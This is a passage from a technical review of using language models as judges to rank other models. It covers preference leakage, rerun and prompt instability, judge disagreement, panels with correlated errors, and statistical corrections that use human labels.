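Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions and higher on programming and writing, presumably because a judge's preferences matter more when many answers are acceptable. Smaller students often had slightly higher leakage scores. Among Llama 3 students, the average fell from 26.8% for the 1-billion-parameter model to 23.4% for the 8-billion one. Li and colleagues think small models may mostly learn features that recur in every answer, such as formatting. But these differences are small compared with the 10-point change from rewriting the judge's instructions, and the highest-scoring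 Qwen2.5 student was the 3-billion-parameter model, which was not the smallest.

### Does it change a real leaderboard?

The evidence from public leaderboards is thin. Li and colleagues compared the rankings of about 40 models that appeared on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena. Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval than on Arena, and the judge itself ranked one place higher.

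Three models moving a combined four places between the two leaderboards is weak evidence. The leaderboards use different prompts, and their voters and judges differ in many preferences besides any preference for models trained on OpenAI's answers. Vicuna was also trained on answers from the ChatGPT of early 2023, which ran mainly on GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 is only distantly related to GPT-4 Turbo, and Li and colleagues found very little leakage between different model series.

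In Xu and colleagues' comparison of teachers, by contrast, the student trained on GPT-4's answers ranked last of seven under GPT-4 judges. If leakage raised its score, the gain was too small to offset whatever lowered it. Leakage is therefore more likely to decide the order of two similar students than to move a poor one to the top.

### A test against human verdicts

Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on pairs of answers with human verdicts, drawn from MT-Bench, Arena votes and another preference dataset. They measured *error bias*, which compares the judge's mistakes in the two directions:

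$$\text{error bias} = \frac{\text{wrong verdicts for the target}}{\text{pairs the target should lose}} - \frac{\text{wrong verdicts for the other answer}}{\text{pairs the target should win}}$$

If GPT-4 wrongly picks the target's answer in 35 of the 100 pairs where that answer should lose, and wrongly rejects it in 20 of the 100 pairs where it should win, the error bias is 35 − 20 = 15 points.

| Method | Error bias |
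|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge against favouritism | 18.3 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One correction for all pairs | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration | 7.3 |

*Contextual calibration* was the only method that helped much. The researchers use a set of held-out pairs to estimate how much the judge favours the student in similar cases, then subtract that bias from its later judgments. Suppose the judge gives a student's answer a 60% chance of being better, which is log-odds of 0.41. If its log-odds in similar cases are 0.5 too high, the corrected value is −0.09, or 48%, and the other answer wins. A single correction for all pairs may have failed because the judge's bias varies with the kind of request.

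It isn't clear that this test measures preference leakage. In Li and colleagues' main description, one side of each pair is a student of the GPT family, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. In their more detailed description, the other side is GPT-4 itself, which they call the target. If so, the 17.8 points are self-preference. Under either description, separating the bias that comes from the judge's relationship to the model from preferences that most judges share, such as one for longer answers, would require an unrelated judge's verdicts on the same pairs.

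The method also requires knowing which answers come from models related to the judge. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) tries to relax this requirement. A judge is calibrated if, when it gives an answer a 70% chance of being preferred, people prefer that answer 70% of the time. A judge that favours its own family is overconfident about that family's answers. The paper's method corrects the judge's probabilities for many overlapping groups of answers. It reduced the errors even for groups not specified in advance, and made the judge better at predicting preferences. In principle, it could correct a judge's overconfidence about models trained on its answers without anyone identifying those models.

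### Tests on newer models

The closest later test found no sign of leakage, but the test was weak. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained Granite 4.1 8B and Qwen3-8B to coach dental hygiene students. They trained each model on sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,800 examples, all written by Claude Sonnet 5. Five judges then graded the models' answers on seven qualities, such as correctness and safety.

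Both students had the same teacher, so comparing them could not reveal leakage. DeShong and colleagues instead measured how much higher Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored the students' answers than OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did. If training on more of Claude's answers made a Claude judge more favourable, this difference should have grown for both students as the amount of training data increased. Nine of the 14 measured changes were larger than chance would explain, but only three of those were in the expected direction and six were in the opposite one. For correctness, scored from 0 to 1, the difference grew by 0.11 for Qwen and shrank by 0.05 for Granite.

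This does not contradict Li and colleagues, who varied the teacher's share of the training data rather than the amount of data. All of DeShong and colleagues' training examples came from Claude, and a student may pick up Claude's style from the first thousand examples. GPT-6.1 Sol also graded unusually on several of the qualities, which makes it a poor standard. DeShong and colleagues also checked whether Qwen and Granite judges favoured the student built on their own family's base model, and found no clear case of it.

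Other recent work tests whether judges favour models from their own developer. *DistressBench* (2026) tested 25 models on supporting people in a crisis, with a panel of Claude, Gemini and Llama judges. Eleven of the models came from a developer with a judge on the panel. Removing that judge lowers every score, because the remaining two must then agree, so the researchers used the other 14 models to estimate the normal fall. Scores for Anthropic's and Google's models fell by almost exactly the expected amount, and the fall for one of Meta's differed from it by 0.022. By contrast, Awuni and colleagues found an average lift of 6.7 points among older open models. The tasks may explain some of the difference, since Awuni and colleagues asked which of two open-ended answers was better, which leaves more room for a judge's taste.

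*CoEval* (2026), a system for ranking models without labelled data, cites preference leakage as a reason to stop judges from scoring any model made by their own developer. That rule would still let a GPT judge score Vicuna, which LMSYS trained on ChatGPT conversations. Also barring judges from scoring models trained on output from their developer's models would prevent this, but outsiders can only apply that rule if developers disclose their training data.

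Developers evaluating their own models don't have this difficulty. Nahhas, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking*, trained a system to pick the children's stories that best reflected a given culture. One judge supplied the training scores. A judge from a different model family, not used in training or in choosing between versions, supplied the scores for the final evaluation. This prevents a judge from grading a model trained on that judge's scores, though the two judges could still share preferences.

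## How much does the ranking change when the judge is changed or run again?

A judge with no connection to the models it ranks can still order them differently from another judge, or differently on a second run. To find out how much of a ranking comes from the judge, researchers keep the models' answers fixed and rerun the judge, change its instructions, or replace it with another model.

### Running the same judge again

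Judges usually run at *temperature zero*, a setting that makes a model pick the most probable token at every step. Even then, the same input doesn't always produce the same verdict. Ayyagari lists some likely reasons. A cloud service processes requests in batches of varying size, which affects how the hardware rounds its sums, and two identical requests may go to different hardware. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the judge writes, and the rest of its explanation may then differ too.

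In October 2026, Yorke measured how much results change when the same judge is run again, using 500 prompts from Arena-Hard v2.0. GPT-4.1 compared GPT-4.1 mini's answers with those of the baseline model, o3-mini, three times in one day with nothing changed. It judged each pair of answers in both orders, and combining the two verdicts gave a win, tie or loss for GPT-4.1 mini on each prompt. GPT-4.1 mini's overall scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but an average of 21.2% of the prompts had a different outcome between two runs.

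The score changed so little because outcomes shifted in both directions. Between the first two runs, 105 outcomes changed, 56 towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards the baseline. Most changed to or from a tie, and only about 2% of prompts went from a win to a loss or the reverse. Changes were also more common when the judge rated the two answers as close. Where a separate run had ended in an exact tie, 43.4% of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% where the judge had strongly preferred one answer.

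A one-point change can still affect a model's rank on a leaderboard where scores are close. When Yorke placed the three runs among Arena-Hard's published results for 27 other models, GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th of 28. The instability matters even more to a developer who trains a reward model on the individual verdicts, because about a fifth of the labels would depend on which run produced them.

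Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each on the answers of ten models. The *flip rate* is the chance that two runs of the same judge disagree about the same comparison. It can be broken down into the share of comparisons on which the judge ever wavered and the chance that two runs disagreed on those. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on Arena-Hard v0.1,

$$0.125 \times 0.396 \approx 0.049$$

so it wavered on one comparison in eight, and its overall flip rate was 4.9%. The second factor was between 34% and 40% for every judge. The judges therefore differed mainly in how many comparisons they wavered on, and that varied enormously. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a flip rate of 0.13% on Arena-Hard, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 9.7% on AlpacaEval 2. These figures may be too low, because Ayyagari did not prevent the cloud service from reusing stored replies.

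Yorke's 21.2% is still more than twice the highest of these rates. Yorke chose two models for their similar strength, which produces more close calls, while Ayyagari compared ten models with Arena-Hard's old baseline, which most of them should beat easily. Each of Yorke's outcomes also combines two verdicts, and a change in either can alter it. Yorke suspects that the judge's written explanation matters most, because outcomes changed on only 2% to 7% of prompts when GPT-4.1 gave a verdict without one. But Ayyagari's judges wrote explanations too, so the explanations can't account for the whole difference.

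### How much of the uncertainty comes from reruns

When Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdicts between runs, the ranking was almost never affected, and its top five contained the same models in all ten runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rankings were less stable, and its top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of the pairs of runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely changed a verdict, but its top five differed in at least 36% of pairs because two models were almost tied for fifth place. The first-place model never changed under any judge.

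Most of the uncertainty about neighbouring ranks comes from the limited number of prompts. To separate this from the effect of reruns, Ayyagari drew 20,000 random samples of the prompts, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the scores for each. Ayyagari counted two neighbouring models as separated if the higher-ranked one stayed ahead in at least 95% of the samples. The table shows how many of the nine neighbouring pairs among the ten models were not separated on Arena-Hard when only the prompts varied, when only the judge's runs varied, and when both did.

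| Judge | Flip rate | Prompts vary | Runs vary | Both vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | 7 | 4 | 7 |

Making the judge perfectly consistent would have separated at most one more pair of models. Most of the models whose order changed between runs were too close to separate with 500 prompts anyway. The exact counts depend on which ten models are compared, and a group with larger differences in ability would have fewer unresolved pairs.

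### Changing the instructions

The same judge can also reach different verdicts when given different but equally defensible instructions. Yorke tested eight versions of the instructions on the same 500 prompts, running each at least twice. The default version has the judge write its own answer, look for mistakes in the two answers it is comparing, and explain its reasoning before giving a verdict. One alternative puts accuracy ahead of helpfulness. Another has the judge give only its verdict.

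Some outcomes would have changed on a rerun anyway. Yorke therefore subtracts the average rerun disagreement of the two versions being compared. With verdicts alone, 41.6% of outcomes differed from the default. The default changed 21.2% of its own outcomes on a rerun and the verdict-only version changed 5.6%, so the excess is

$$41.6 - \frac{21.2 + 5.6}{2} = 28.2$$

percentage points. The table gives five of the eight versions.

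| Instructions | Change in score | Outcomes that differ from the default | Outcomes that change on a rerun | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | | | 21.2% | |
| Default, described as a coding task | +0.5 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 |
| Accuracy first | −0.5 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 |
| Verdict only | −4.1 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 |
| Accuracy first, verdict only | −4.0 | 46.6% | 2.0% | 35.0 |

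Putting accuracy first in the judging criteria changed the results on individual prompts, but roughly as many moved in one direction as in the other, so the overall score changed by less than it can in an ordinary rerun.

Asking for the verdict alone made the judge much more repeatable, perhaps because rounding differences have fewer tokens in which to grow. It also made the judge less discriminating, with ties rising from 18.5% to 43.5% of comparisons. Only 4% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. The shorter instructions also left out the steps of solving the problem and looking for mistakes, so the missing explanation may not be the cause. The more repeatable version isn't necessarily better. Yorke had no human verdicts or answer key for most of the prompts and can't say which version is more accurate.

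One programming prompt had a checkable answer because it came with three worked examples. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three, and o3-mini's passed them all. In a run from May 2026, GPT-4.1 with the default instructions gave a decisive win to the program that failed. It chose the program that passed when told to put accuracy first, and also when Yorke repeated the default instructions in August. This single case doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

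### Replacing the judge

In the May runs, Yorke also replaced GPT-4.1 with two other judges under the default instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the overall score by only 0.18 points but changed 38.3% of the outcomes, 19 percentage points more than rerunning GPT-4.1 did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed slightly fewer outcomes, 35%, but lowered the score by almost 4 points. The number of changed outcomes is therefore a poor predictor of how far the score will move.

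In Ayyagari's rankings of ten models, replacing the judge usually changed the order more than rerunning it did. On Arena-Hard, rankings from two runs of the same judge had an average Kendall's tau between 0.90 and 0.98, while tau between different judges ranged from 0.42 to 0.87. Even moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 gave a tau of 0.78, which means about 5 of the 45 pairs of models changed order. The judges agreed more on AlpacaEval 2, where tau was between 0.87 and 0.96. The lowest Arena-Hard figures may exaggerate the disagreement, because a length limit cut off about 13% of the models' answers and judges may differ in how they treat unfinished answers.

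Ayyagari also tested 15 orderings that there was some reason to expect, such as a company's flagship model beating its smaller one, or a new version beating the old one. An ordering passed if all ten runs reproduced it. Twelve passed with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only judge, but only eight passed when every judge had to agree.

In three of the seven failures, the judges preferred different models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was the only judge that ranked itself above Qwen3-235B, which could be self-preference or another effect of the unfinished answers. Two more failures occurred because one judge's ranking changed between runs. Gemini put Llama 4 Maverick ahead of Llama 3.3 70B in only six of its ten runs, which is unsurprising given their win rates of 39.6% and 39.3%.

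In the last two comparisons, every judge contradicted the expected result, but the expectation may have been wrong. All the judges preferred Qwen3-Next-80B to the larger Qwen3-235B, even after an adjustment for length. They also preferred Qwen3-235B to Claude Opus 4.5, but Claude's answers were 43% shorter, and after a length adjustment the result depended on the judge and the method.

Requiring ten runs out of ten is strict. If a majority of each judge's runs is enough, 10 of the 15 orderings pass. Ayyagari chose the orderings, so the one-third failure rate does not estimate how many published comparisons a second judge would overturn.

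### Five judges against the same votes

Han and Kim could test which judge is closer to human voters because each of their 4,000 Arena comparisons came with a vote. The voters had a statistically clear favourite in 23 of the 33 pairs of models. The last column of the table gives the number of those 23 pairs in which the judge also had a clear favourite, and the number in which it was the same as the voters' favourite.

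| Judge | Kappa with votes | Tau with voters' ranking | Same clear favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 of 14 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 20 of 21 |

When GPT-6 Luna clearly favoured one model in a pair, it matched the voters' choice only half the time, and collecting more of its verdicts would probably not have helped. Han and Kim drew random samples of up to 100 verdicts for each of the 23 pairs in which the voters' favourite won at least 60% of the time. Luna failed to settle on that favourite in 16 pairs, Opus in 8 and Sonnet in 6. Haiku and Flash-Lite each settled on it with 25 verdicts in 22 pairs, whereas 50 or more human votes were needed in eight pairs. A good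 judge's verdicts can therefore be less noisy than individual human votes, but a judge poorly matched to the voters repeats its mistakes when run again.

People who have no human votes often check one judge's result with a judge from another company. In this study, the check helped only by catching Luna's mistakes. Luna and another cheap judge agreed on a clear winner in 8 of the 23 pairs and were right about 7 of them, but the other 15 pairs had no agreed result. Checking Haiku against Flash-Lite did not help, because both were wrong about the same pair. Someone with only the two judges' verdicts could not tell whether the check was catching mistakes or the judges were making the same ones.

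### Why the smaller Claude matched voters better

Han and Kim did not test why Haiku was closer to the voters than Opus and Sonnet, which are larger models from the same company. They suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness, and less to presentation, than casual voters do.

In their data, the voters put the three Claude models in the last three of the nine places. Haiku's tendency to mark those models down exaggerated the voters' preference but did not change the order much. Opus and Sonnet favoured them, and both moved Claude Opus 4 up from seventh place to fourth. The more a judge favoured Anthropic's models, the lower its kappa was. From most favourable to least, the judges were Luna, Opus, Sonnet, Haiku and Flash-Lite.

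The favouritism and the kappa are both comparisons with the same votes, so they show where the judges and voters disagreed, not why. Still, a high tau doesn't prove that a judge is unbiased. Haiku's bias had little effect on the ranking because the voters leaned the same way, and it might have more effect with another set of models.

### The limits of the study

With nine models, one reversed pair changes tau by 0.06, so the differences between judges look more precise than they are. Han and Kim also simulated judges that made as many errors as the real ones, but at random. Every real judge's tau was within the range that such random errors could produce. The evidence that the errors are systematic therefore comes from differences in how judges treated each company's models, not from tau.

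Each comparison has only one vote, and some votes are odd. When all three cheap judges chose a winner, they all disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time, compared with 3.5% if their disagreements had been independent. The judges may share a bias, or the voter may have chosen an answer that most people would consider worse. Voter noise probably explains much of the excess, because odd votes largely average out over a pair of models, and all three judges were wrong about only one of the 23 pairs.

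Han and Kim had registered six judges in advance but dropped an open-weight model after seeing the results of the three Claude judges. They say they dropped it because they had not opened an account to run it. Their prediction of a median tau above 0.8 would have failed even with the sixth judge, because a perfect score from it would have raised the median only to 0.78.

Luna had more influence on the result. Han and Kim ran it with reasoning turned off, and can't tell whether the model or that setting caused its poor results. Haiku also ran without reasoning and did well, so the setting alone doesn't make a judge unreliable. Without Luna, the median of the remaining four judges is again 0.78, just below the prediction.

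### When a judge that is often wrong can still rank models

The optimistic view that Han and Kim tested comes partly from *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024). *JuStRank* used 48 judges to score 63 models' answers to Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, about 1.5 million scores in all, and compared each judge's ranking of the models with Arena's ranking on difficult English prompts. Eight of the judges were reward models. The other 40 came from prompting each of ten language models in four different ways.

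The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B, had a tau of 0.83, so it put about one pair in twelve in the wrong order. Several small reward models did almost as well, including one with 8 billion parameters that reached 0.82. Judges that did better on RewardBench, which tests single comparisons, were not always better at ranking models. These top scores are slightly inflated because the list shows only the best combination of question and scoring method for each judge.

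The way the judge was asked to rate answers mattered nearly as much as the choice of judge model. Asking for a score from 0 to 100, or for a label from "very bad" to "very good", generally worked better than asking whether an answer beat the baseline's, though not with GPT-4o. Comparing with the baseline may have worked less well because the baseline was a poor match for many of the 63 models.

A little algebra shows when errors on single answers are harmless. Suppose voters prefer model A to model B on a share $w$ of prompts. The judge reverses the voters' choice with probability $e$, whichever model they chose, and also has a bias that takes a share $b$ of the wins from A. Then A's win rate with the judge is

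$$w' = 0.5 + (1 - 2e)(w - 0.5) - b$$

An unbiased judge that is wrong 30% of the time shrinks every lead to 40% of its size but never reverses one. If voters prefer A on 70% of prompts, the judge picks A on 58%. A bias of 3 points against A lowers that to 55%, and A still wins. If voters prefer A on only 55% of prompts, the judge picks A on 52% without the bias and 49% with it, which reverses the order. Even without the bias, distinguishing 52% from an even match would take about 2,500 prompts.

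A judge with unreliable verdicts can therefore rank models well only if its errors fall about equally on all the models, the differences between models are larger than any remaining bias, and there are enough prompts. Gera and colleagues found evidence for the first condition. They measured a judge's bias towards a model as the model's win rate with that judge minus its win rate with voters, averaged over opponents. Judges whose bias varied more from model to model tended to produce worse rankings, with a correlation of −0.56 between this variation and ranking quality.

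Most of the judges shared some of these biases. Many ranked the open model Athene-70B first, far higher than voters did. The judges' median rank for GPT-4-0613 was 38th, while voters ranked it 27th. Replacing one judge with another that shared these biases would not have revealed either mistake.

They also found that when voters preferred the stronger model in a pair about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B, as judge, usually preferred it more than 90% of the time. This may be because voters' tastes vary while a judge applies one taste throughout, or because the judge relies on superficial signs of a strong model. Either way, the larger gaps make it easier to rank the models with few prompts.

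The equal-errors condition does not always preserve the true ranking when the judge gives grades. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) proves that if a judge treats every model the same way, its scores can identify the true ranking when there are two possible grades, but not necessarily when there are three or more. Suppose the true grades are 0, 1 and 2. Model A deserves a 2 for half its answers and a 0 for the rest, an average of 1.0. Model B deserves a 2 for a tenth of its answers and a 1 for the rest, an average of 1.1. A judge that mistakes every 1 for a 0 treats both models the same way, but it gives A an average of 1.0 and B an average of 0.2, which reverses their order.

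### Close models are the hard case

The second condition, that models differ by more than the judge's bias, fails most often in practice. The 63 models in *JuStRank* varied widely in strength, while a developer usually wants to know whether a new version is slightly better than the last. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) recalculated tau with Arena using only pairs of models whose benchmark scores differed by no more than roughly the improvement that recent papers report.

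| Benchmark | Tau, all pairs | "Close" means a gap under | Tau, close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.87 | 2 points | 0.20 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.82 | 2 points | 0.32 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 2 points | 0.21 |
| MT-Bench | 0.79 | 0.5 points | 0.35 |

A tau of 0.87 means that about 93% of pairs are in the same order as in the voters' ranking, while 0.20 means about 60%, not far above chance. Part of that fall comes from sampling error. With 805 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% can be as much as 1.8 points, so even a perfect judge would get many of the close pairs wrong. Still, the finding undermines a common kind of evidence in recent papers on preference training. According to Xu and colleagues, more than 90% of these papers report only AlpacaEval results, and a typical improvement is about 2 points.

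How much the ranking changes depends on the kind of task as well as the gap between the models. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) had judges rank models on marketing ideas, whose quality is largely a matter of taste. Spearman's rho between the judges and panels of human experts was usually 0.35 or lower, and changing the judge often reordered the models. Norman and colleagues found that a judge could move by up to 14 places in a ranking of 21 judges from one benchmark to another, so a judge's good result on one kind of task is weak evidence that it will do well on the next.

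A judge's past success may not carry over to newer models either. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), which is about judging search systems, points out that researchers validate judges on existing systems and then use those judges to find the best of the next generation. The human votes in Han and Kim's study date from 2025, and most of the judges are newer than the models they compared. But in late 2026, the models developers most want to rank may be stronger than any judge that has been checked against human votes.

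## Which corrections make a ranking more reliable?

Adding judges dilutes a bias that only one of them has, but it doesn't reduce a bias they all share. Removing a shared bias requires evidence from outside the judges, usually human verdicts.

### Panels of judges

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed replacing one large judge with several small ones from different developers. The panel consisted of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. Each judge scored the candidates on Arena-Hard in the usual way, and the scores were averaged. The panel's ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.778 with Arena's, compared with 0.667 for GPT-4's ranking. This means that the panel ordered about 11% of model pairs differently from Arena, while GPT-4 ordered about 17% differently. The panel cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4 Turbo.

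Much of that gain came from the choice of judges, since each panel member alone did better than GPT-4. GPT-3.5, the best of them, had a tau of 0.730. Verga and colleagues also had the judges check answers to three sets of factual questions. The panel's kappa with human markers was 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867, and the best single member's was 0.749, 0.902 and 0.873. The panel did about as well as the best member without anyone having to know which member that was. It was Haiku on two of the sets and Command R on the other, and a researcher without human markers would not have known which to pick.

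### Why nine judges can be worth two

The case for panels goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If nine judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 90% of the time. But judges often make the same mistakes. Two judges that are each wrong on 30% of items will both be wrong on 9% if their errors are independent, but on 17.4% if their errors have a correlation of 0.4.

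Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics to convert this correlation into a number of independent votes. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.4 are equivalent to $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.4)$, or about 2.1, independent judges. The table shows that adding more judges helps little.

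| Judges | No correlation | Correlation of 0.2 | Correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.5 |

Kohli tested nine models from seven developers as judges on 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.44, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 1.99 independent votes. Their majority vote was right on 92.7% of the pairs, while the best single judge was right on 95.5%. A majority vote of nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on 99.5%.

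The results were similar on three sets of questions about whether one statement follows from another or best explains it. Each question had 100 human labels. On one set, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02% of them.

Choosing judges from different companies helped little. On the same set, judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39 between companies and about 0.44 within one. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason first raised the average to 0.46. Kohli also tried giving more accurate judges more weight and estimating each judge's typical errors from the pattern of votes. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

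Ambiguous questions are not the main cause of the judges' shared mistakes. On questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent votes. Some of the shared mistakes may reflect disagreement among people rather than mistakes by the judges, since Kohli counts nine errors even when 55 of 100 people choose one label and all nine judges choose the other.

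Kohli used the correct answers to identify the best judge. In practice, evaluators without those answers may choose a worse judge, which a panel could beat more easily. Shared errors also do less harm to a ranking if they favour no particular model. A panel therefore reasonably protects against choosing a bad judge, but it will often do worse than a good single judge, as the five-judge majority did in Han and Kim's study.

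### Taking turns

Having a whole panel grade every answer multiplies the number of grades needed. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) has the judges take turns instead. With five judges and MT-Bench's 80 questions in random order, the first judge grades a candidate's answers to questions 1, 6, 11 and so on, the second grades 2, 7, 12 and so on, and each judge grades 16 answers. The candidate needs only 80 grades, the same as with a single judge.

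This works because judges differ in how harshly they grade a given model. Call the difference between one judge's average grade for a model and the whole panel's average the judge's offset. Over the panel, the offsets add up to zero, so they cancel if every judge grades the same number of answers. If a random judge grades each answer, some judges grade more than others and the offsets add noise. With $n$ questions and $B$ grades per question, the variance of a model's score, apart from the part due to the choice of questions, is

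$$\frac{\sigma_\beta^2 + \sigma_\gamma^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}{nB} \;\text{ with random judges,} \qquad \frac{\sigma_\beta^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}{nB} \;\text{ with rotation}$$

Here $\sigma_\beta^2$ is the variation between a model's answers to the same question, $\sigma_\gamma^2$ is the variation between the judges' offsets, and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the remaining variation. For Llama 3.3 70B on MT-Bench, the three values are 0.238, 0.503 and 1.130, so rotation lowers the numerator from 1.871 to 1.368, a 27% reduction. For the other four models in the study, the reduction was up to 40%.

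Zhu and colleagues then repeatedly drew five grades per question from a larger set and checked how often the resulting ranking of the five models matched the ranking from all the grades.

| Who grades | Kendall's tau | Wrong model in first place |
|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 0.661 | 51.3% |
| A random judge for each answer | 0.916 | 32.8% |
| All five judges for one answer | 0.938 | 27.2% |
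| Judges in rotation | 0.960 | 20.0% |

Using several judges accounts for most of the improvement, and rotation adds a smaller amount. The last column makes the results look worse than they are, because the panel's top two models had average grades of 8.75 and 8.72, so swapping them does little harm. On MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations, all three ways of using several judges recovered the panel's ranking almost perfectly.

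This test uses the panel's own ranking as its standard, so it cannot reveal a bias that the panel shares. Rotation also removes only part of each judge's self-preference. The five models judged themselves as well as one another, and Qwen 2.5 7B ranked itself joint first although the panel ranked it last. In a rotation of five judges, a fifth of its score still comes from its own grades.

### Pulling judges towards a consensus

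*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrects each judge's verdicts so that its scores move towards the average of all the judges. It uses Elo ratings, a system from chess that updates two models' scores after each comparison. The winner gains $K$ times the difference between its actual and expected results. With the usual $K$ of 32, a model with a 60% chance of winning gains $32 \times (1 - 0.6)$, or 12.8 points, if it wins.

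UDA trains a small neural network to adjust $K$ and the result for each comparison. The network compares the two answers with each other and with the judge's own answer to the same prompt. If the winning answer closely resembles the judge's, the network might lower $K$ to 10 and count the win as 0.7 of a win, so the model gains only 1 point. Training needs no human labels because the network learns to bring the judges' scores closer to their consensus.

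Zhang and colleagues trained the network on Arena-Hard prompts, with ten models as both candidates and judges, and tested it on 100 new prompts with human labels. The average spread between the judges' scores for the same model fell by 63.4%. The average correlation between a judge's scores and the human scores rose from 0.651 to 0.812.

The plain average of the ten judges, without UDA, had a correlation of 0.89, so averaging is enough for someone who can afford to run all ten. UDA could be more useful to someone who wants to run one cheap judge after the network is trained, because it brought weak judges close to the level of strong ones.

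Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, UDA may reinforce it. When they removed the information about the judge's own answer from the network, the judges agreed with one another even more closely, but their average correlation with human judgments fell to 0.510, worse than with no correction. Without the human labels, the closer agreement would have made this version look better.

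### Correcting scores with human labels

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge that grades 90% of each model's answers correctly can still overrate one model by 10 points and underrate another by 10.

A judge that is weaker than the candidates can reverse their ranking. Suppose a judge marks 100 yes-or-no questions against its own answers, 80 of which are right. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 10 more. The judge marks those extra right answers wrong because they differ from its own, and marks the models' wrong answers right because they match. It gives A 95 and B 90, although the correct scores are 85 and 90.

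A small set of human labels can correct this. Let $\tilde s$ be the judge's verdict on a comparison, 1 if the candidate wins and 0 if it loses, and $s$ the human verdict. The judge decides $N$ comparisons, and people and the judge both decide another $n$. The corrected win rate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - \tilde s_j)$$

The corrected win rate is the judge's win rate plus the average difference between people's verdicts and the judge's. For example, a candidate might win 58% of 10,000 comparisons according to the judge. If it wins 57% of another 200 according to the judge but 50% according to people, the judge's win rate is 7 points too high, and the corrected win rate is 51%.

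The 200 human labels alone would have given 50%, with a standard error of 3.5 points. If the judge agrees with people on 80% of comparisons, the corrected figure has a standard error of 3.2 points, which is as precise as using 250 human labels alone. A refined version averages the corrected figure with the human-only one, using the weights that give the smallest error. In this example, the result is as precise as using about 312 human labels alone.

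Dorner and colleagues prove that this saving has a limit. No unbiased method that uses only these verdicts can multiply the value of the human labels by more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. More verdicts from the judge cannot raise this limit. They also prove that $\rho^2$ is at most one half when the judge's agreement with the correct verdicts is at least 50% but no higher than the candidate's own score. The correction then at most doubles the value of the labels, so a researcher still needs at least half as many as without a judge.

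For example, if a candidate gets 90% of its answers right, a judge that is correct 90% of the time does no better overall than marking every answer right without reading it. At best, out of 100 answers, the judge flags all 10 wrong ones and 10 right ones as wrong. Then $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and 100 human labels are as informative as 180 would be without the judge.

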